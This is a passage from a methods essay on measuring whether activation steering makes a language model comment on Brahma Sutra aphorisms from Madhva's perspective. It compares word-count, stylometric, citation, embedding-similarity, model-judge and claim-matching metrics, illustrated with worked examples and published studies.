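δ = ln[(y_M + c) / (n_M + C − y_M − c)] − ln[(y_R + c) / (n_R + C − y_R − c)]

Here y_M and y_R are the number of times the word occurs in each commentary, and n_M and n_R are the lengths of the commentaries in words. The prior count c is a number of imaginary uses of the word, added to both sides in proportion to how common the word is in general, and C is the total of the prior counts for all words. The imaginary uses pull the estimate for a rare word toward no difference. The second step divides by the standard error:

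variance ≈ 1/(y_M + c) + 1/(y_R + c)

z = δ / √variance

Suppose each commentary supplies 10,000 words and the prior counts add up to 1,000 (all the numbers are invented).

| Word | Madhva | Ramanuja | Prior count | Difference in share | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 700 | 640 | 65 | 0.60 points | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| Vishnu | 40 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 points | 1.26 | 3.8 |
| chariot | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 points | 3.43 | 1.1 |

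For "Vishnu", δ is ln(42/10,958) − ln(12/10,988), or about 1.26. The variance is 1/42 + 1/12, or about 0.107, and its square root is 0.327, which gives a z of 3.8. Subtraction would have put "the" at the top of the list and δ alone would have put "chariot" there. (The variance formula is rough for "chariot", because it assumes that the real counts are well above the prior counts.)

Many researchers delete function words such as "the" and "of" before counting. Monroe and colleagues advise against this because "her" was a political word in the abortion debate. Deleting function words is even riskier in Vedanta, where the dispute between Madhva and Shankara depends on words like "not", "other" and "same", and the first aphorism is largely about "then" and "therefore".

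An experimenter who keeps every word with a z above 1.96, the usual 5% cutoff, will also keep some words that differ only by chance. Among 4,000 words with no real difference between the schools, about 200 would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction. The formula also treats each use of a word as independent, although a commentator who discusses a chariot once will name it several times in a few lines. Requiring a word to appear under at least ten aphorisms removes most such cases.

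To score a new comment, the experimenter can multiply each word's share of the comment by its z and add up the results. A high total means the comment's word use is closer to Madhva's English commentary than to Ramanuja's. A hand-made list of devotional terms cannot show this. The total does not depend on word order or on who is speaking, so "the soul is other than Brahman" and "the soul is never other than Brahman" get nearly the same score.

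### Distance in style

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, mostly sets doctrine aside and compares habits. Its best-known measure is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002 to help identify the authors of disputed texts. It uses the most frequent words in a collection, often a hundred or more, nearly all of them function words. For each word i and text T,

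z_i(T) = (f_i(T) − μ_i) / σ_i

where f_i(T) is the word's share of the text, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that share across the collection. The distance between the text and an author A is the average gap over k words:

Delta(T, A) = (1/k) × Σ |z_i(T) − z_i(A)|

The author with the smallest Delta is the closest match. Dividing by σ_i keeps very common words such as "the" from dominating the score. Delta usually needs a few thousand words of text, because one extra "of" in a 100-word comment can change that word's frequency by a quarter. An experimenter therefore has to pool many comments and cannot score them individually.

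Delta has a more serious weakness here. Shankara and Ramanuja share a translator, so if Delta groups them together and sets Madhva apart, it is probably detecting the difference between translators. This makes Delta a poor measure of perspective, but a useful check for whether steering has picked up a translator's style. If steering toward Madhva brings the function words closer to those of his translator, Subba Rau, the vector carries Subba Rau's style, though it may carry other things too.

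Grammar helps identify where a commentary comes from, though less than vocabulary does. Tannor, Dershowitz and Lavee (2022), in *Style Classification of Rabbinic Literature for Detection of Lost Midrash Tanhuma Material*, trained classifiers to assign blocks of 50 words to one of six classes of early rabbinic literature. A simple model that used single words and strings of two or three words was right 86.7% of the time. A model restricted to grammatical features was right 56.0% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The held-out blocks came from the same works as the training blocks, so both figures are probably too high for unfamiliar texts. An expert read 50 passages from a medieval anthology that the word-based model had assigned to one class, Midrash Tanhuma, and judged that 30 belonged there.

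A larger neural model reached 92.2% on the held-out blocks but did much worse on a small sample from the anthology. Tannor and colleagues suspect that it relied on spelling conventions missing from the new text. A stylometric score for steered comments could fail the same way, because a model's modern English differs from the language of every commentary in the collection.

### Inferring a position from citations

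Citations seem more informative than vocabulary about a writer's position, because writers choose authorities to support their claims. The most famous attempt to infer a position from citations concerns American news.

In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo (2005) searched the Congressional Record for speeches in which members of Congress cited any of 200 think tanks and policy groups. They noted each member's score from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal organisation that rates members by their votes. On the scale they used, a centrist scores about 50 and a liberal scores higher. They then counted how often news outlets cited the same groups and estimated the ADA score of a member of Congress with each outlet's pattern of citations.

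With only two think tanks, the calculation might look like this:

ln(citations of the first / citations of the second) = a + b × ADA score

Suppose members who score 50 cite the two equally often, and members who score 90 cite the first four times as often as the second. Then b is (ln 4) / 40. A newspaper that cites the first twice as often as the second scores 50 + (ln 2) / b, which is 70.

The method infers a group's position from the members of Congress who cite it, so nobody has to decide whether the Brookings Institution is liberal. Groseclose and Milyo left out editorials, letters, and mentions that only reported a group's actions, such as filing a lawsuit. They found that every outlet except Fox News' *Special Report* and the *Washington Times* scored to the left of the average member of Congress. The *New York Times* and *CBS Evening News* were closer to the average Democrat than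 to the centre.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan became the study's main critic and returned to it years later (Nyhan 2012). His central objection was that journalists and politicians may cite a group for different reasons. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has an elaborate operation for getting its material to conservative members of Congress. Nyhan argued that if these members cite it more than reporters do, the reason may be this marketing rather than liberal bias in the press.

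Groseclose and Milyo acknowledged that their method could go wrong if citations in Congress and in newspapers arose in different ways. They replied that the same habits might well affect both groups, and that if they did not, nobody could predict the direction of the error. They also pointed out that their measure adjusts to events. If liberal think tanks earn more respect by predicting something correctly, moderates in Congress will cite them more, and a newspaper that does the same will not appear to have moved left. This answers the charge that a group's reputation drives the result, as long as its reputation changes equally in Congress and in newspapers. It does not answer the point about Heritage, which concerns a difference between the two.

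According to an article on VoxEU, John Gasper found that the study's finding of liberal bias essentially disappears if the analysis leaves out one group, the National Taxpayers Union. The estimates also changed with the years studied. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, a critique of Groseclose's later book, objects that citations are a very indirect measure and suggests looking at how outlets report economic news under presidents of each party. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2007) admired what the study had achieved on a hard problem but thought "bias" was the wrong word, because the method compares outlets with Congress and not with an unbiased standard.

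An experimenter could adapt the method to Vedanta by replacing Congress with the commentators, the think tanks with the scriptures and the newspaper with the steered comment. The same objections would apply. A model may cite the Upanishads because they are famous and not, as a commentator does, because an opponent has just cited them. With three commentators, a single much-quoted text could decide the outcome, so the experimenter should repeat the scoring with each scripture left out in turn. A citation that the schools share, like the Taittiriya line under 1.1.1, is no evidence of which school the steered comment follows.

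According to Gelman (2011), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro extended the citation method from counting think tanks to counting phrases. Republicans talked of "personal accounts" for Social Security and Democrats of "private accounts", so a newspaper's choice between the two suggests its slant. Both phrases refer to the same policy, which makes the choice a cleaner signal than a word like "baby", which also reflects what the speaker wants to discuss. For Madhva and his rivals, the equivalent would be different names for the same thing, such as "Vishnu" or "the highest Person" in a comment where the aphorism has "Brahman".

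### How often the commentators cite scripture

A cruder citation metric is whether a passage cites scripture at all. Bose computed it for the commentators in Darshana Graph, the collection of aligned commentaries, by searching for phrases such as "as it is said" or "the scripture declares". He also searched for signs of refutation, such as "the opponent argues" or "this view is untenable".

| Commentator | Passages citing scripture | Passages refuting an opponent | Average length in characters |
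|---|---|---|---|
| Madhva | 17.1% | 2.0% | 513 |
| Ramanuja | 5.2% | 4.6% | 1,136 |
| Shankara | 2.8% | 7.2% | 1,848 |

A citation phrase appears in 17.1% of Madhva's passages and 2.8% of Shankara's. If an unlabelled passage is equally likely to be by either man, finding such a phrase favours Madhva by about 6 to 1, while finding none favours Shankara by less than 1.2 to 1 (97.2 to 82.9). Most passages by either man contain no citation phrase, so for most passages the count gives almost no evidence of who wrote them. Against Ramanuja, the closer rival, a citation phrase favours Madhva by only about 3 to 1.

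Weak evidence adds up over several passages if they are independent. For a set of ten passages with k citing ones, the odds in favour of Madhva over Shankara are

6.1^k × 0.853^(10 − k)

If two of the ten passages contain citations, the odds are about 10 to 1 for Madhva. If one does, they are about 1.5 to 1 for Madhva, and if none do, they are about 5 to 1 for Shankara. Two stock phrases could therefore change which commentator the odds favor for a set of ten.

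Bose warns that his patterns are an unvalidated first attempt, that they miss citations worded differently, and that they sometimes match text that contains no citation. They probably miss many citations, since Shankara quotes the Upanishads constantly and the patterns matched only 2.8% of his passages. That figure more likely reflects how often Thibaut's translation uses one of the listed phrases than how often Shankara cites scripture. Copyists can also affect the count. Tannor and colleagues found that, in one manuscript, a passage with the formula "As it is said in Scripture" lacks some of its telltale phrases.

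Shankara's passages are also more than three times as long as Madhva's, so each one has more room for a citation. Per 100,000 characters, Madhva has about 33 citing passages and Shankara about 1.5, a ratio of 22 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Neither ratio applies to steered comments of 100 words. For those, the experimenter would need to cut the human commentaries to the same length and count again.

The rates also vary more with the type of text than with the school. Nimbarka founded another school of Vedanta, and Srinivasa wrote a sub-commentary to defend him against critics. They share a doctrine, but the refutation rate is 13.2% for Nimbarka and 42.0% for Srinivasa. Bose points out that a work written to answer critics would have a high rate whatever its doctrine. Ramanuja uses a citation phrase in 5.2% of his passages, while Adidevananda, of the same school, uses none. Across eight commentators,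 those who cite more tend to refute less (correlation about −0.32), but Bose gives no significance test and treats the pattern as a suggestion for further work.

These phrases can point to the wrong commentator. The polished invented comment contains both "scripture declares" and "This view is untenable". With Bose's rates, the first phrase favours Madhva over Shankara by about 6 to 1 and the second favours Shankara by 3.6 to 1, so together they slightly favour Madhva. The comment's last sentence makes clear that it takes Shankara's view, but contains neither kind of phrase.

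### What word counts showed in steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used several automatic measures to test steering in free text. They steered thirteen open models with mean-difference vectors to try to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading difficulty of the models' summaries. Each setting normally covered 250 source texts.

For the topic experiments, Braun and colleagues used news articles that each had two prominent topics from a set of 50. The topics came from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One topic, for example, has "children", "parents" and "birth" among its top words. The researchers measured a summary's focus on a topic in three main ways. First, they reduced the summary's words to dictionary forms, added up the weights of the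 topic's top words that appeared in it, and divided by the total weight of all the topic's top words. Second, they calculated the share of the summary's tokens that matched the top words. Third, they used the LDA model to estimate how much of the summary belonged to the topic.

The averages for the smallest Llama model were as follows.

| Measure | Neutral prompt, no steering | Prompt naming the topic | Steering strength 1 | Steering strength 2 |
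|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary forms | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Matching tokens | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| LDA estimate | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

At strength 1, steering had about the same effect as asking for the topic in the prompt. At strength 2 the effect was clearly larger, but its size depended on the measure. The LDA estimate more than doubled, while the score for dictionary forms rose by less than half. All three measures rose, but they all use the same LDA topics, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. None of them measures whether the summary contains anything true or sensible about the topic.

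At high strengths, quality fell in two stages. First, the models invented facts that suited the steering, more often with sentiment than with reading difficulty. One article was about Finnair, an airline criticized after wrongly claiming it did not fly over Ukraine. With a positive sentiment vector at strength 1.5, the smallest Llama model wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector. At strength 5, the topic scores also fell because the text had broken down.

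A word count can keep rising while steering makes the text worse. VADER, one of the sentiment measures, uses a word list and some added rules to score text from −1 to 1. In the smallest Llama model, the average VADER score was −0.02 without steering, 0.27 at strength 1 and 0.86 at strength 2. In a separate check on 250 summaries, a model judge rated faithfulness to the source and fluency from 0 to 1. Average faithfulness was 0.93 without steering, 0.92 at strength 1 and 0.69 at strength 2, while fluency was 0.98, 0.93 and 0.45. An experimenter who chose the strength with the highest VADER score would have picked strength 2, where the summaries were much less faithful and fluent.

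Braun and colleagues conclude that steering suits broad properties such as style and sentiment, and that combining a moderate steering strength with a prompt best balances control and quality. They did not test steering toward a school of thought, which is a harder target than a topic.

### When the vector supplies the words

A steering vector can raise a word's frequency without any change in what the model is arguing. At its last step, a model turns the activations into a score for every word it could write next. If the experimenter adds αv at the final layer, and if one ignores a rescaling step, the score of word w changes by

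α × (u_w · v)

where u_w is the list of numbers the model uses to compute that word's score, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If u_w · v is 0.5 for "Vishnu" and α is 4, the score rises by 2. That multiplies the odds of "Vishnu" against an unaffected word by about 7.4, whatever the sentence is about. When the experimenter adds v at an earlier layer, later layers also respond to it, but most of this direct push usually survives.

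The experimenter can compute u_w · v for every word in the model's vocabulary before generating any comments. If "Vishnu" and "grace" rank near the top, the experimenter should score the comments again with those words excluded. A stricter test is to steer the model again while preventing it from writing those words. If a scholar still finds Madhva's reasons in the new comments, the vector affects more than word choice.

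Another useful control is a keyword prompt, an instruction for the unsteered model to comment on the aphorism using the words "Vishnu", "grace" and "devotion". The prompt does not mention Madhva or his views. If these comments score as high as the steered ones, the word list cannot be used to distinguish taking a perspective from following an instruction to use certain words.

### When the list and the vector share a source

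Suppose an experimenter builds the vector from Subba Rau's translation of Madhva and then scores the output by counting the 50 words with the highest z in the same translation. The vector pushes the model toward whatever distinguishes that text, including those words, so the score will almost certainly rise. The rise shows little more than that steering had some effect.

The topic experiments by Braun and colleagues had this problem. They built each topic vector by contrasting a written description of the topic with descriptions of the other 49. The description of the family topic includes the words "kids", "mother", "birth", "children" and "parents", which are also among the top words used for scoring. The vector was tested on new articles, but the scoring still counted words from the description used to build it.

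A held-out word list comes from texts that were not used to build the vector. The easiest method is to build the vector from half of the aphorisms and the list from the other half, but both halves would still be in Subba Rau's English. A list from a different translator, or from a later follower of Madhva such as Jaya-tirtha, is better. Central terms like "Vishnu" will appear on any reasonable list, so the experimenter should report the score with and without the words that the two sources share. The held-out list adds no evidence if the whole effect comes from those shared words.

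The experimenter should also fix the list before seeing any steered text, because someone who adjusts a Madhva list after reading steered comments will tend to keep the words that the vector produces. Beijen and colleagues adjusted their list after reading a test set of 27 documents, which was reasonable in their case. Like any measure, the list also has to distinguish Madhva's own writing from Ramanuja's, and the experimenter should check this on aphorisms that weren't used to make the list.

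### Using a school's terms to refute it

Philosophers have to name the views they reject. Commentators on the Brahma Sutras customarily state an opponent's case before answering it, and Ramanuja sets out the Advaita position at great length under 1.1.1. His commentary would therefore score high on a count of Advaita terms, even though he is Advaita's leading critic.

In *HistoLens*, Zeng (2024) counted terms in the *Yantie Lun*, a record of a debate at China's Han court in 81 BCE over state control of salt and iron. Sang Hongyang spoke for the Legalists, who favoured strong laws and state power, and a group of scholars spoke for the Confucians. The text is split almost evenly, with 116 statements by Sang and 123 by the scholars, but Confucian terms outnumber Legalist ones because Sang argues with Confucian concepts and cites Confucian heroes such as the sage-king Shun. Both sides also mention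 the Legalist statesman Shang Yang, whom Sang praises and the scholars criticise.

Zeng takes the imbalance as a possible sign that the two schools were merging, but it may only mean that Sang was addressing people who respected Confucius. The count is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires reading the arguments.

A reader can mark each sentence of a comment as the writer's own claim, a report of someone else's view, or a rejection of it, and then count only the first kind. The reader should do this before any scoring and without knowing which vector produced the comment. Automating the marking would save time, but the results so far are not encouraging. When Bose used a small language model to extract claims from the commentaries, the model failed to attach a specific school to about 70% of the claims, even where the prompt made the school clear.

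Marking sentences that report another view removes the vocabulary of rejected views from the count, but it cannot help when a writer uses Madhva's words to assert Shankara's conclusion. In the polished invented comment, only "Some opponents hold that the soul needs no grace" reports another view. Without this sentence, the comment still has 4 listed words out of 40, so its score remains 10%.

### Invented and misapplied citations

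Language models sometimes cite passages that do not exist. A citation count includes these along with the real ones, and a vector that makes the model cite more will probably produce more of them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in steered commentaries. The nearest figure comes from PhilKG, a project that used a language model to extract information from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. According to Bose, an independent review found that its citation extraction was 48.5% accurate and that the output also contained impossible dates. PhilKG's model took citations from a text it was given, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often a model invents them from memory, but it is a good reason to check them.

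A citation can be real and still not support the claim it is attached to. The polished comment says that the soul needs grace because "scripture declares that the knower of Brahman attains the highest". The line is genuine, but it doesn't mention grace, and an opponent could use it to argue that knowledge is enough.

For a test of modest size, a scholar can check every citation, in this order.

| Check | Example of a citation that fails |
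|---|---|
| The work and the passage exist | A verse number beyond the end of the chapter |
| The wording is right | A real verse with "by the Lord's grace" added to it |
| The passage supports the claim | The line on the knower of Brahman, used to prove the need for grace |
| The target school reads it that way | A verse on the unity of soul and Brahman, read as Shankara reads it |

A script can do much of the first two checks by searching digital collections of Sanskrit texts, if the model quotes closely enough or gives a verse number. The other two need someone who knows the school. The experimenter should report how many citations passed each check, because a drop from twenty to six is itself a finding about the vector.

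Madhva's own practice complicates the first check, because he quotes many passages that nobody can trace, some from works otherwise unknown. The Advaita scholar Appayya Dikshita attacked him for this in the sixteenth century. The modern Indologist Roque Mesquita argued that Madhva had composed many of these passages himself, while defenders reply that the sources may be lost. A steered model might therefore produce an untraceable verse because it has learned Madhva's manner. The verse still should not count as a valid citation unless it appears in Madhva's works, since a reader of the comment would take it for scripture.

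### Where counting still helps

The easiest use of a word count is to find the range of steering strengths whose outputs are worth reading. If no word changes in frequency between α = 0 and α = 1, the vector is probably too weak in that range. If a handful of listed words keep becoming more frequent while the variety of the text falls, the vector is too strong. Braun and colleagues measured variety as the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs. A text that repeats "Vishnu" eight times has a perfect score on the Madhva list, but its seven word pairs are identical, so its variety is only 1/7. Counting each listed word only once per comment also prevents repetition from raising the score.

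Counts can also show what a vector has picked up besides doctrine. An experimenter can run the log-odds comparison on steered and unsteered comments, without a preset word list, and read the words with the highest z-scores. Terms such as "dependent", "distinct" and "grace" would be mildly encouraging. If the top words were mostly archaic connectives from Subba Rau's prose, that would be a reason to rebuild the vector before asking a scholar to spend a day on its output.

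The counts also help to choose which comments the scholars read. Thirty comments picked at random will mostly be ordinary, so the experimenter can add a few with a high word score and an unfavourable verdict from the model judge, and a few with a low score and a favourable verdict. The scholars can then resolve these doubtful cases. The main accuracy figure must exclude the added comments, because the experimenter chose them for being difficult.

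## Comparing outputs with reference commentaries

An experimenter can also compare a steered comment with Madhva's own commentary on the same aphorism, which serves as the reference. No scholar has to read each comment, and unlike a word list, the comparison can account for what the comment says about the aphorism. But measures of similarity differ in what they count as the same.

### What each method treats as the same

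Suppose the reference contains this sentence, a paraphrase of Madhva's position:

> Release comes from the grace of Vishnu, and not from knowledge alone.

One steered comment reverses the claim, and another rewords it:

> Release comes from knowledge alone, and not from the grace of Vishnu.

> God frees people; understanding by itself does not.

BLEU, a measure from 2002 that became the standard for machine translation, counts shared word sequences. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. Then it combines the four shares:

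BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, and B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. All 12 words of the reversed sentence appear in the reference, as do 10 of its 11 word pairs, 6 of its 10 triples and 2 of its 9 four-word sequences, which gives it a BLEU score of 0.59. The reworded sentence shares only the word "not" with the reference and scores 0.

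ROUGE, designed for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. On single words, the reversed sentence scores 12/12 and the reworded one 1/12. Both measures therefore give the higher score to the sentence that contradicts Madhva.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with similar ones. A language model turns each word into an embedding that depends on its context. Each word in the reference is then paired with the most similar word in the output, by cosine, and the average over the reference is

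recall = (1/n) × Σ max cos(rᵢ, xⱼ)

where rᵢ is the embedding of the i-th of the n reference words and the maximum runs over all output words xⱼ. Precision does the same from the output's side, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two. "God" can now partly match "Vishnu". A sentence vector goes further and represents the whole text as one embedding, so that a single cosine compares the two texts.

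| Method | Two texts are the same when | Reversed sentence | Reworded sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | They share word sequences | High | Near zero |
| BERTScore | Their words have close counterparts | Probably high | Probably middling |
| Sentence vectors | Their overall content is alike | Probably high | Probably middling |
| Model judge with the reference | The judge finds that they agree | Low, if it reads carefully | High |
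| Claim matching | They relate the same concepts in the same way | Low | High, if "God" counts as Vishnu |

Whether sentence vectors reflect a text's claims depends on their training. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a widely used kind of sentence vector, includes a test on 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. People had rated each pair from 0 to 5, and a high rating required the same claim with the same reasoning, which is nearly the definition of a shared perspective. Methods with no training on such pairs did badly. For vectors trained on such pairs, correlation with the human ratings fell by about 7 points when the training data left out the test topic. A general-purpose embedding has probably not been trained on such pairs about Vedanta.

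*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) identifies opposing arguments about the same claim as the hardest case for a search system that has to find arguments on one side, because both sides share so many words with the claim. Rival commentaries on one aphorism are opposing arguments of this kind.

### Why raw similarity misleads

Two texts about the same passage will be somewhat similar even if they interpret it differently. In *PaliBench*, Metzger and Phophichit (2026) compared English translations of 1,700 passages from the Pali Canon by three monks, Bhikkhu Sujato, Bhikkhu Thanissaro and Bhikkhu Bodhi. The average cosine similarity between two translators' versions of a passage was 0.891 for Thanissaro and Bodhi, 0.876 for Sujato and Bodhi, and 0.859 for Sujato and Thanissaro. Commentaries vary more than translations, so the figures for Vedanta commentaries would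 be lower, but much of any score would still come from the shared aphorism.

A serious error may lower this score only slightly. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, describes a verse in which the daughters of Māra, the tempter, promise to bind the Buddha with the snare of lust and bring him under their father's power. In one model's translation, they promise to bind Māra himself. That translation still had a cosine of 0.815 with the nearest human version, only 0.044 below the average between Sujato's and Thanissaro's translations.

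Embeddings can also hide a difference in word choice that matters to scholars. Metzger and Phophichit count it as an advantage that "monks" and "mendicants" receive nearly identical embeddings, since a fair test of translation should not lower the score for a synonym. But they later explain that Sujato's choice of "mendicant" is an argument about how to make the Pali term clear to modern readers without associations from other religions.

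### The relative similarity score

The remedy is to compare similarities with each other. For a comment x, a target commentary T and rival commentaries R₁, R₂ and so on, all on the same aphorism,

relative score = sim(x, T) − max[sim(x, R₁), sim(x, R₂), …]

The score is positive when x is closer to the target than to its nearest rival. Subtraction works because it removes what the commentaries have in common. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, so that similarity is a dot product, and write Madhva's vector as c + m and Ramanuja's as c + r, where c is the part they share. Then

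x · (c + m) − x · (c + r) = x · m − x · r

and the shared part c drops out.

In the following example (with invented numbers), vector A makes the model write devout prose full of scripture, while vector B makes it express some of Madhva's own interpretation.

| Comment | Madhva | Ramanuja | Shankara | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Vector A | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
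| Vector B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | +0.05 |

Vector A raises similarity to Madhva by 0.10, but it raises similarity to Ramanuja by 0.11, so the relative score falls slightly. Vector B raises similarity to Madhva by less, but it makes the output more similar to Madhva than to Ramanuja. An experimenter who looked only at the Madhva column would choose vector A.

Zero is not a neutral value for this score, because the score uses the larger of two rival similarities, and noise tends to make the larger one too high. If all three true similarities were equal and each measurement had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the relative score would average about −0.011. The experimenter should therefore report how much the score differs from that of unsteered comments on the same aphorisms. Scoring a comment by a later follower of Madhva in the same way shows how high a faithful text can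 be expected to score.

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) uses a similar measure to study words such as "some", which logically allows "all" but usually suggests "not all". It plots similarity to the suggested (pragmatic) reading against similarity to the logical one, with and without steering. On this plot, a steering vector that raises both similarities moves the points along the diagonal, while one that changes the interpretation moves them across it.

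### The reference in the middle

A relative score can still favour one commentary for reasons unrelated to the vector. Metzger and Phophichit had ten language models translate the 1,700 passages and recorded which human translator each output was closest to. Eight of the ten models were closest to Bodhi, on 63% to 74% of passages.

| Model | Bodhi | Sujato | Thanissaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.4% | 48.6% | 11.9% |
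| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.5% | 42.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (lowest of the eight) | 62.6% | 13.5% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (highest for Bodhi) | 73.5% | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Bodhi's versions are also closest to the mean of the three translations, with an average similarity of 0.963, against 0.957 for Thanissaro and 0.952 for Sujato. If a model writes a middle-of-the-road translation, it will be near that mean, and the closest human text will usually be Bodhi's, even if the model was not trained on his work. The gaps are small, but counting only the nearest translator gives that translator full credit for a passage, however narrow the difference.

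Metzger and Phophichit doubt that position explains everything. They think the models may be converging on the most conventional academic style, which would deprive readers of the variety among human translators. They also suggest that Claude's lean toward Sujato may come from training on his translations, or from a general preference for modern English. They tested none of these explanations. A new translation by a fourth person would help, because it would show how often Bodhi's translation is the closest to a text it did not influence.

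In the Vedanta experiment, Ramanuja's commentary probably falls between the other two. On 1.1.1 he agrees with Shankara that the fruit of ritual is perishable, and he shares Madhva's belief in a personal Lord. A vague comment is therefore likely to match Ramanuja, which makes a vector for Madhva look less effective than it is and a vector for Ramanuja look more effective. The experimenter can check whether Ramanuja's commentary is in the middle by computing the similarities among the three human commentaries before steering. Measuring the change from unsteered comments removes much of Ramanuja's advantage, because those comments also drift toward the middle.

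### Steering toward one translator

The closest published experiment steered models toward a translator rather than a commentator. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used seven novels, each with two professional English translations. When a Taoist in *Dream of the Red Chamber* agrees to go along with someone, one translator writes "Such being the case," and the other writes "Very good, I will go with you then".

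For each novel and model, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish between the two translators and the unsteered machine translation. On average, it classified 86% of unseen paragraphs correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. They then steered three small models toward each translator, using 20 sample paragraphs, and recorded the probability the classifier gave the intended translator. They also computed COMET, a measure trained on human quality ratings that compares an output with the source text and a reference, here the intended translator's version.

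The published figures give the target translator's probability and the combined probability of both translators, so the rival's probability is the difference. The table covers the two Gemma 2 models.

| Method | 2B: target | 2B: rival | 2B: gap | 9B: target | 9B: rival | 9B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to translate | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
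| Mean-difference vector | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Trained intervention (ReFT) | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Scalena and colleagues selected the features that best distinguished the translator from the machine and moved them to their typical values. They recommend this method, and on the smaller model it produced the highest probability for the target. The mean-difference vector produced a lower probability for the target but also reduced the rival's, so its gap was slightly larger. Differences of 0.02 between rounded averages mean little, but the ranking of methods can clearly depend on whether the comparison includes the rival. The table omits the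 third model, Llama 3.1 8B, because its unsteered figures are inconsistent. The two translators' total of 0.24 should give an average of 0.12 each, but the published figure is 0.08.

COMET scores barely changed, staying between 0.67 and 0.70 on the smaller model and between 0.67 and 0.73 on the larger one, while the target's probability doubled, tripled or quadrupled. Scalena and colleagues used COMET to check that quality had not suffered, so stable scores were a good result for them. The scores also show how little a general similarity measure may change when the style of a text moves toward its reference.

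The classifier had the opposite weakness. At very high steering strengths, it gave the two human translators a combined probability approaching 100% for some languages, even though the output was mostly nonsense. It had learned to choose among three kinds of competent prose and had no category for gibberish. Trained classifiers and relative scores therefore need a separate check that the text makes sense.

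Scalena and colleagues also tried selecting features by contrasting the target translator with the rival instead of with machine output. The target's probability stayed at 0.27 on the smaller model and rose from 0.33 to 0.35 on the larger one. Contrasting Madhva with Ramanuja may likewise help less than hoped.

### Giving the judge the reference

A model judge can read an output and its reference and identify where they agree, which cosine similarity cannot do. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reference helps a judge. They built writing tasks from professional texts by composing instructions that could have led to them. For 200 of these tasks, 36 annotators with a background in writing scored the answers of nine models. The researchers tested whether the judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the same answer in a pair as the annotators did.

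| Task | Judge with the reference | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 64% |
| Write from an instruction alone | 92% | 56% |

Without a reference, the judge's agreement fell from 92% to 56% on writing from an instruction alone, the task that leaves a writer the most freedom. Guessing would give 50%. Removing the scoring guide instead lowered agreement less on every task, to between 72% and 78%. With only 50 tasks of each kind, every percentage is uncertain by several points, but a 36-point drop is far too large to be chance.

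These people judged the quality of writing, so the result doesn't show that a judge with a reference can tell Madhva from Ramanuja. In 10.5% of cases the reference was also a model's text, which Feng and colleagues used because it had beaten the professional one in a blind comparison. Still, a reference should help at least as much with Madhva, because it supplies the knowledge a judge is most likely to lack. A judge working from memory may know only the textbook summary of Madhva's thought, but can look up what he says about "therefore" if his commentary is at hand.

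The judge should see all the rival commentaries, not only the target's. The experimenter can label them A, B and C in random order and ask which one the comment agrees with on the meaning of "then", of "therefore" and of "Brahman", allowing "none" as an answer each time. This makes the judge's score relative and hides which commentary is the target. The method works only if the references are right. For example, Bose's short excerpt for Madhva gives a reason that is nearly Ramanuja's, so a judge that received it as the reference would reward the wrong argument.

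### Matching claims

The most direct way to compare two texts is to break both into claims and check which ones they share. For 1.1.1, a scholar might list four claims of Madhva's: the student must be fit, the enquiry rests on Vishnu's grace, Brahman has every quality in full, and the soul is not Brahman. A comment gains a point for each of these claims it makes and loses one for each it contradicts. The polished invented comment from the beginning, with its opponent and scripture, gains a point for grace but loses one for saying that the soul was never other than Brahman. The plain one, about people who really are trapped, gains a point for grace and another for distinguishing the soul from Brahman.

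Bose automated the extraction for Darshana Graph with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. From about 14,300 records, the model extracted relations between concepts, such as "is identical to" or "is the cause of", with a supporting quotation for each. It was limited to thirteen types of relation, and a script discarded any others. The process produced 28,322 relations and cost about three dollars.

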